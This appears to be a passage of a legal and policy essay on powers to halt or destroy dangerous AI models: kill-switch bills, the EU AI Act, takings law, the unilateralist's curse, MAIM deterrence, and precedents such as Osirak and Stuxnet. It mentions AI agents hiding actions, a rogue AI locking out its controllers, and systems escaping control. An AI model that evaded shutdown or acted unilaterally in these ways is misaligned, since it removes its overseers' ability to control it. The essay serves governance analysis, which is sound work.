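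These conditions would make it very hard to justify deletion. An official can't lift an order to destroy a model after the danger has passed, and deletion is the least restrictive measure only if every way of halting the model would fail. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is for cases where a company refuses to contain its system. OpenAI's difficulty was that it didn't understand its own alerts, and a power to overrule an unwilling developer would not have helped with that. The panel's other proposals might have helped, since they would shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours and require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

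Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a proposed power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Such a cap could prevent an emergency instead of responding to one, but regulators would need to decide what to count. A limit on AI-written code would disrupt ordinary engineering at a company like Anthropic. A company could easily satisfy a limit on systems that work without human input by having an employee approve each step without reading it. Computing power is easier to measure, but a better method can get more research out of the same chips.

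None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". A separate proposed ballot measure, summarised in *All Initiatives* from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, would create a commission that could issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities.

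### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 went further. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also require measures to reduce the danger if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion, 3% is about $1.1 billion, which equals 55 days of the highest penalty in Lieu's bill.

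The European power is limited because it comes from product-safety law. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a withdrawal as stopping further supply. Neither involves deleting the provider's own copy, and both concern the European market, so the model could keep running elsewhere. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore struggle to use Article 93 against an unreleased system that was improving itself in an American datacentre.

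The British government rejected an amendment that would have created an AI shutdown power, but it has general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. These regulations can provide for the destruction of property, with or without compensation. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the destruction of a model would be permanent. Ministers did not use this part of the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it is untested against an AI developer. As written, however, it gives them a clearer route to ordering destruction than any of the AI-specific proposals.

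China relies on its wider system for managing emergencies. Under guidance from 2025, providers of generative AI services should classify security incidents by severity, prepare response plans and contain the damage. The guidance is not a dedicated shutdown law, but the authorities have other powers. Under the Cybersecurity Law, for example, the State Council can approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. A Chinese developer would have much less opportunity than Anthropic to contest an order in public or in court.

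| Power or proposal | What triggers it | Effect on the model | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four incidents has occurred | Proportionate action up to a shutdown, weights preserved | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development suspended or restricted | Bill under revision |
| California report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control | Least restrictive effective measure | Recommendation |
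| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Law |

### A shutdown mechanism as a target

Security specialists worry that a mechanism for turning off a widely used model would attract attackers. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares kill switches to a chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. The article calls kill switches another backdoor and warns that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on the AI agents that these switches control.

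The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way to read other people's messages, while Lieu's bill would only let CISA tell a developer to use its own controls, with no connection to the developer's servers. The flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the chip's encryption while evading the government's access, but it did not let strangers read messages. The better lesson from Clipper may be that a mandatory control can fail against someone determined to get around it, which is a reason to test a shutdown mechanism before relying on it.

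Any developer that runs a model can already stop it, so some of this danger exists without a law. A mandate could increase it, because companies might respond by replacing many slow controls with one fast, central control. An intruder or a disgruntled employee could then shut the system down with one command instead of dozens. Requiring two or more people to approve a full shutdown would help, as would verifying that an order came from the government. Customers would also need a fallback, and the bill would have the Secretary consider one when writing the rules.

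How much damage an attacker could do depends on what the mechanism does. Someone who triggers a halt causes an outage, which could be dangerous in a hospital but ends when the company restarts the model. A mechanism that erased the weights and every backup would let the same attacker destroy an asset worth billions of dollars. A foreign government might find that more attractive than stealing the weights. Security is therefore a moderate objection to requiring a halt mechanism, but a very strong objection to requiring a deletion mechanism.

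The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its human controllers, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. In such a scenario, a legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability would help only if the company had put the controls out of the system's reach. The bill leaves such details to CISA's rules.

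### Vague triggers, abuse and open weights

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would use the proposed switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill specifies who, but it answers the other two questions only partly, since it does not define "shut down" and a loss-of-control scenario could include fairly ordinary misbehaviour. The drafters had a reason to write broadly, because a narrow list might leave out whatever the next system does. A broad trigger is acceptable for an hour of throttling, but for a complete shutdown the bill should require something closer to California's standard of compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe.

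A broad trigger also makes abuse easier. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had happened, choose the response and rule on the company's petition. The officials the Secretary must consult could not veto the order. It is easy to find a concealed action by a model, so an administration that disliked a company could cite a single one and keep the company's main product offline for weeks before a court ruled. The government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this a realistic concern.

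Supporters of Lieu's bill can reply that the government has already shown it can take a model offline without a report to Congress, a finding that fits a statutory definition or a route to court, all of which the bill would require. That is a fair argument for having a statute, but it doesn't explain why orders under this one would have no expiry date. The bill could instead make orders lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended them.

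Open-weight models are the hardest gap to close. A company that gives its model away and earns little from it would not meet the revenue test, however dangerous the model was. Even if the bill covered that company, an order could stop only the copies the company ran itself. Guthrie raises a similar problem about foreign developers when he says that China will not stop. The power still has value because the most capable models in 2026 mostly run on the servers of a few American companies, but that value will shrink if open models catch up.

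### Taking property by destroying it

No statute authorizes an American official to order a model destroyed. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even to keep production going during the Korean War. A president who ordered a company to erase its model's weights would face the same objection. Disgorgement orders would not provide the missing authority, because they depend on a company's unlawful use of data.

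Even with a statute, the government might have to pay the developer. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, and unpublished weights and training code would probably qualify. A temporary halt is easier for the government to defend than erasure, because the developer can use the model again when the halt ends. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

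The government's best defence is public necessity, an old doctrine that lets officials destroy property to prevent a greater disaster. During a fire in San Francisco in December 1849, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owners had been removing their goods and claimed they could have saved more. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court held that Geary owed them nothing, because the demolition was necessary and the house would have burned anyway.

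*United States v. Caltex* (1952) extended similar reasoning to war. As Japanese forces approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals so that the enemy could not use them. The government paid for the fuel and equipment the Army had used or destroyed, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require it to pay for the terminals.

Caltex is the closer match for a dangerous AI model. If a foreign intelligence service had broken into the developer's network and was about to copy the weights, erasing them would deny an enemy a valuable weapon, much as burning the terminals did. But both cases involved an immediate danger. A model that engineers have stopped, encrypted and moved to an isolated machine is more like a house on a street where the fire is already out. The more successfully engineers have halted the model, the weaker the government's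 claim that it had to destroy it.

Courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a Texas woman whose house the police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote that whether the government must pay in such cases remained an important and open question.

Compensation would also be hard to calculate. The usual measure is fair market value, which could be very low for a model that no one may lawfully run. The company would argue that the training methods were still worth billions and that the government had destroyed them along with the model. To value those methods, a court would have to judge what the model could have become, without being able to run it.

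### Code as speech

A developer might also claim that destroying its code violates the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption software. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the court never reheard it. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That court still left room for the government to regulate what the code does.

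Training code fits that reasoning fairly well, since engineers write and read it. Weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument or an instruction, and a self-improving system may have set them without any person choosing them. A court could decide that weights are more like a machine than a text, but no appeals court has settled the question.

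Even if weights are speech, the government could defend an order aimed at what the system does rather than at any idea it expresses. Courts usually ask whether such a rule serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe would satisfy the first requirement, but deleting the weights might fail the second if sealed storage would work equally well. An order that also required engineers to destroy their notes or stop discussing their methods would be much harder to defend than one limited to the weights.

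### A hearing before an irreversible act

The Constitution normally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property, but there are exceptions for emergencies, some of them broad. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first holding a hearing, even if it still had some value for other purposes. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the inspectors were wrong.

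An official could cite that case to justify erasing a model immediately. But it may take months to establish whether a model is out of control, whereas an inspector can tell fairly reliably whether a chicken is rotten. A company that wins its lawsuit could also use the damages to replace the chicken, but not to buy back the same model.

Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure. The government has a strong case when it orders a halt. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the owner could get a decision on temporary relief, normally within five days. Lieu's bill has a similar deadline, although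 the Secretary could meet it without acting.

The same test favors holding a hearing before destruction. The model may have cost more than $100 million to train, the alarm may well be false, and once the system has stopped, the government has little need to hurry. A judge could hold a closed hearing within days, with independent experts to examine the storage and the evidence of danger. The government would have a good reason to delete first and hold the hearing afterwards only if the halt were failing, for example because intruders were already copying the files.

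A statute could reserve destruction for that case and require a hearing in every other case. It could also set the compensation in advance, so that a company would have less reason to hide a flaw for fear of losing its model. The law would bind only companies and people within American jurisdiction, so a judge in Washington could not order the deletion of a copy on a server in another country if that country's government wanted to keep it.

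## Acting alone against someone else's system

A person or government that wants a dangerous system gone may have no court to turn to, or may have asked one and been refused. The remaining option is to act unilaterally, which at its most serious means destroying someone else's system without lawful authority. Whoever acts this way decides alone whether the danger is real.

Insiders, such as engineers at the company, are usually the best informed. They have working passwords, may know where the checkpoints are, and may have seen evidence that nobody outside has. They also tend to have lawful options. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, an engineer may pause a run but has no authority to wipe the storage. If managers overrule the pause, the engineer can still go to the authorities, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger.

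A private outsider knows the system mostly through press reports and what the developer chooses to publish. A state has intelligence services and armed forces, and it can wait for a better moment to act. But a state is seldom impartial, since wrecking a rival's best system also helps its own companies. And the rival may have nuclear weapons.

### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone is risky even for people with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take some step alone, and each will take it if they think it is good for everyone. Only one member has to think so for the step to happen, so the outcome depends on the most favourable judgement in the group. The most favourable of many estimates is usually too favourable, for the same reason that the winner of an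 auction has often paid too much.

Suppose that *N* parties could each destroy a system that ought to be left alone, and that each independently makes the mistake of thinking destruction right with probability *q*. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that someone acts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| Parties able to act | Someone acts, if *q* is 1% | Someone acts, if *q* is 5% |
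|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

If any one of ten parties can destroy the system, and each would independently and wrongly do so one time in 20, the system will be destroyed about 40% of the time. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party estimates the value of the step with a random error and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, a single party has about a 16% chance of taking it, and the chance that at least one of four parties takes it is about 50%.

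Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless, and the errors are as often too low as too high. But the result depends on the errors being independent. If all ten parties read the same false intelligence report, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that someone acts falls back towards 5%. Consulting one another would then help little, since they would all agree.

The curse also applies to reversible steps, though it does less damage. If one party halts a system by mistake, the owner can restart it, and the worst outcome may be what Bostrom and colleagues call a costly tug-of-war. If one party destroys the system, the other nine cannot bring it back, even if they all disagree with the decision.

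Developers who each decide alone whether to keep building are in the same position. If ten developers could each build a system that would escape control, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that somebody builds it is again 40%. Once one developer does, the others' restraint does not prevent the escape. The real figure is probably higher, because the model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, whereas a developer also stands to make money by deciding that its system is safe.

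Someone who destroys such a system could therefore claim to be correcting a mistake that the curse produced. That claim is reasonable, but the curse also applies to the person destroying the system. Bostrom and colleagues extend it to "spoilers", who can single-handedly prevent something that everyone else wants, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto. The outcome then depends on the lowest estimate in the group. With ten possible builders and ten possible saboteurs, the most optimistic builder would start the project, the most frightened saboteur would attack it, and the opinions of the other 18 would have no effect.

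### Deferring to others, and the time it takes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest alternative to acting alone is to share evidence and reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence about an intrusion, and they understood it only when they shared what they knew. But the evidence may be secret or dangerous to spread, and well-informed people can still disagree.

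A party that can't talk to the others can still discount its own judgement. Before acting, it should ask why everyone else with the same power has held back, and assume that its own estimate is probably the highest. In one worked example, a sole party should act whenever it estimates a benefit above zero. With two parties, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four it reaches 1. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few people could do this calculation for a real decision.

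The party can instead keep its own opinion but leave the decision to someone else, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The decision could go to a court, a majority vote, or even the tallest member of the group, since any single decider removes the bias towards action. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following year.

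Deferring to a rule is harder between countries. Often no international rule exists, and if every state follows its own law, the state with the most permissive law decides for all. Holding a vote requires deciding who can vote. Limiting it to parties able to destroy the system excludes those who never acquired the means because they thought destroying it was a bad idea, as well as the millions of people who use the system or would suffer if it escaped.

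Historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, are an objection to conformity. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved the past, but they reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. Ellsberg is a poor model for someone who deletes an AI system, because he gave the public the material it needed to judge him, while deletion removes much of the evidence that would show whether the danger was real.

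A more serious objection is that consulting others takes time. If a system will escape in an hour and a vote takes a day, a rule of always consulting first makes it impossible to stop the escape. Bostrom and colleagues note that communication can be slow and costly, but they do not discuss cases where the delay would be disastrous. Some of their remedies need not cause delay in an emergency, though. A party can imagine how a vote would go or apply a stricter threshold to its own estimate, and a group can vote on a rule months in advance.

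Urgency also justifies only the step that is urgent. If a party cuts a system's network connection within the hour, it has the rest of the day to discuss deletion. The decision is harder when a party can destroy the system but not halt it, and can see that nobody else will act. Even then, it should be suspicious of its own sense of urgency, because the party that most overestimates the danger will often also most underestimate the time left.

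### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for states, a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the proposal does not ask states to defer to anyone.

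The argument is that the only state with superintelligence might develop weapons and defences that left every other country helpless, perhaps even against nuclear attack. If it lost control of the system instead, other countries would suffer too. Either prospect gives rivals a strong reason to stop the project early. They also have the means, because frontier AI needs enormous datacentres that are hard to hide or protect. A state that understands this should conclude that a bid for dominance is not worth starting.

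Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM will arise by default, with or without a treaty. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on a ladder of escalation, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacentres, and by letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for dominance. On their account, an attack requires only that one rival believes a project is a threat, which is the condition under which the unilateralist's curse operates.

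MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is different. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM's attacks as pre-emption and compares them with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, however, MAIM's proponents wrote that destabilizing projects should "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off a dangerous race for some years while states negotiate something more reliable.

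In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction that governments would behave this way into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, but they show how a plausible prediction can be unlikely when it depends on several steps.

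### Detection and red lines

A state can deter only what it can observe, and satellites can locate a datacentre but can't show what its chips are computing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in time.

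A foreign intelligence service has to judge from a distance what an AI model will be able to do, which is difficult even for the model's developers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay MIRI publishes as its author's view and not the institute's, points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training ends.

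Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. They add that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to notice. Inspections could reveal more. That may be right, but OpenAI, with full access to its own machines, needed more than three weeks from the first alert in June 2026 to work out what its agents were doing. An outside intelligence service that took as long might act too late, or attack a project that had already stopped.

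MIRI's essay also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to get states to allow inspections of one another's projects, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. The essay suggests that a state might have to threaten unrelated assets to get inspectors in, and says such blackmail would be unprecedented.

Even a well-informed state has to decide what it will not tolerate. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a state could approach any such line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The leading laboratories of late 2026 illustrate the problem, since no single day will separate their present mix of human and AI research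 from fully automated research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the threshold for retaliation is vague. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who do not know exactly what would cause a NATO country to shoot them down but are still more cautious than they would be if no NATO country ever did. These are good examples, but they involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile. Training a better model is ordinary business, and a company may not realise that it has provoked anyone until the first attack.

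### Escalation and recovery

The state under attack may retaliate rather than accept the sabotage as a warning. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Given that risk, the Chinese government might choose not to attack an American AI project, and its threat to do so would then deter nobody. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

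Even a credible threat may become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* considers the possibility that AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Without these less escalatory options, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early critique of MAIM, described threats to sabotage a rival's project as "unilateral and coercive" and warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They also argue that the race for superintelligence creates a risk of war with or without MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war if it had no less drastic way to slow its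 rivals.

Officials can fear a rival without any doctrine, but a doctrine can change what they do when they are afraid. A doctrine of preparing attacks, and expecting them from others, makes the preparations look normal and shortens the time officials have to reconsider.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. MIRI's essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worth it. It argues that sabotage would usually only delay an AI project, because engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and an attack is unlikely to reach all the hardware. Its author had not yet seen a tabletop exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he calls the sample limited. If denial fails, the attacker has to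 threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

Rehman and colleagues add that a state gains little by giving in. Stopping its own project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every state. A state that continues must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and other states learn what kind of rival they face from its refusal to negotiate.

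MAIM would deliver a long halt more than destruction, because the owner of a datacentre wrecked by a missile can run any surviving copy of the weights on other chips. Keeping projects open to attack also conflicts with keeping them secure. For readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and have less need of missiles. The same weaknesses would also help thieves. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a rival's weights as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft doesn't address the worry about loss of control, since it leaves the dangerous system in two places instead of one.

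Other researchers want to reduce what a state loses by coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, an idea it takes from the Cold War practice of making forces able to survive a first strike. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb a datacentre, but this does not help against a system that escapes everybody's control.

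### Yudkowsky's case for enforcement by states

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a different argument for force in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also called for a limit on how much computing power anyone may use and for tracking of AI chips. He argued that member countries should enforce the agreement against non-members, and MIRI's essay quotes his most controversial line, that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this carried some risk of nuclear war.

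Yudkowsky rejected some readers' view that the article encouraged attacks on laboratories. He meant that states should use force under a published rule, so that people could foresee it and avoid it by complying. He also argued that individual violence would not achieve its aim, because an attack on one company leaves the others running, and that it would make the international agreement harder to reach.

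Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses the unilateralist's curse, because a group would set the rule before any particular case arose, and the rule would also bind the enforcers. Under MAIM, by contrast, each state judges its rivals for itself. MIRI's later draft agreement, which includes sabotage as a last resort, keeps an element of Yudkowsky's idea. But a country that never signed has not deferred to the group, and it would see little difference between an airstrike by ten governments and an airstrike by one.

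Risking nuclear war makes sense only to someone who thinks that a large training run would very probably kill everyone and that a strike would prevent this. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and expects another country to repeat the run within a year would be accepting a terrible risk for very little benefit.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

States have attacked other countries' dangerous technology before, and two nuclear cases offer some evidence of what the attackers gained. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. It destroyed the reactor completely, which makes it a favourable case for testing what a strike can achieve.

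Israel has claimed that the attack set Iraq back by at least ten years. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote in 2006 that there was no evidence of any delay, and that the raid might have sped the programme up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who used new Iraqi sources, found in 2011 that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme.

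Khidhir Hamza, who worked for the Iraqi programme, said that it grew from about 400 specialists to 7,000 after the attack. He later made claims about Iraqi weapons that proved wrong, so his numbers may be unreliable. There is better evidence that the programme moved into secrecy. France had supplied Osirak and international inspectors visited it, but much of what replaced it was hidden from them. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons a decade later, and it took defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections to end the effort.

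Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI's essay, it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Officials in the Obama administration told The New York Times that the worm had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more sceptical, partly because Iran replaced the broken machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to computers far from Natanz. The security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010.

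Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison, the United States' bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, supports the same conclusion. A leaked preliminary intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within days. In all three cases the attackers gained some time but disagreed about how much, and in two they lost track of part of what they were trying to stop.

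An AI project could be a better or worse target than a nuclear reactor. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and a country that lost tens of thousands of them might wait a long time for more. But xAI says it built its first Colossus datacentre in 122 days in 2024, and AI code, unlike a reactor, can be restored from a backup. Secrecy would probably hurt MAIM more than it hurt Israel, because MAIM depends on countries being able to see each other's projects, and a strike that drove the victim to hide its next one would remove that visibility.

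### An individual in a criminal court

An insider or private outsider who destroyed a company's system would probably be committing a serious crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional, unauthorised damage to a computer with up to ten years in prison for a first offence. The law also applies to the company's own employees. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted more than 600 of his employer's files. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court ruled that his job did not authorise him to do harm by deleting them.

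The defendant's best defence would be necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who obstructed a tax office, the defendant must have chosen the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no legal alternative.

A jury might agree that deleting files is a lesser evil than a catastrophe, but the other requirements of the necessity defence are harder to meet. The danger must be imminent, which would cover a model that is copying itself to outside servers but not a training run that will finish next spring. The defendant would also have to explain why deletion seemed likely to work, given the backups and the rivals a few months behind. Prosecutors would ask why the defendant had not first warned the company, the police or CISA. An insider who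 had given those warnings and watched the escape continue would have a real argument, unlike an outsider who attacked a datacentre because of a general fear of superintelligence. Even the insider might struggle in federal court, since the Supreme Court said in 2001 that it was an open question whether judges may recognise the defence when a statute doesn't provide for it.

Juries can acquit even when the legal rules favor conviction. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged the chimney of the Kingsnorth power station, after they argued that they were protecting property elsewhere from climate change. The verdict set no precedent, and someone planning to delete a model could not count on a similar one.

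### The law between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The ban on threats matters for MAIM, which relies on them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too.

Hendrycks and Khoja contend that a state could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. The UN Charter allows self-defence when "an armed attack occurs", and training a model in one's own datacentre is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, using the standard that US secretary of state Daniel Webster set after the 1837 raid on the steamer *Caroline*. The need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Israel pleaded self-defence after bombing the Osirak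 reactor, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council can authorise force, but the United States or China could veto it.

A cyber operation may count as force. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial guide by a group of lawyers, counts Stuxnet as force because it caused physical damage. Most of the group would not count an operation that only interrupted a computation, although it might still violate the other country's sovereignty.

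For acts short of force, international law offers two excuses, both set out in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. One is countermeasures, which allow a state to break an obligation towards another state that has wronged it, in order to make that state comply with the law. The state must usually give notice first, and its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Interrupting the system temporarily could meet that last condition much more easily than deleting its code. Only states can take countermeasures, so private hackers could not rely on them.

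Countermeasures also require the target to have done something unlawful, and no treaty prohibits building superintelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against grave harm. If they are right, a government that let a reckless project continue might be breaking the law, and other states could then consider countermeasures. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires in law, and a state's duty to regulate its own companies would not by itself give other states a right to disable those companies' systems.

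The other excuse is necessity, which does not depend on any wrongdoing by the target. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and leaked oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested. This is the nearest precedent for a government destroying someone else's dangerous property beyond its borders.

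But the ship was already a wreck and was not on another country's territory. The Commission's articles allow the plea only if the act is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. The plea cannot excuse aggression, which rules out an airstrike on a foreign datacentre. It also fails if the state helped to create the danger, so the United States or China would struggle to use it while their own companies are building similar systems.

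Hungary tested the meaning of "imminent" when it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because of the environmental danger. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Experts disagree far more about superintelligence than they did about the dam. The case would be much stronger against a system already spreading through foreign networks. The affected country's government might also consent to outside help, which would make the operation lawful without a plea of necessity.
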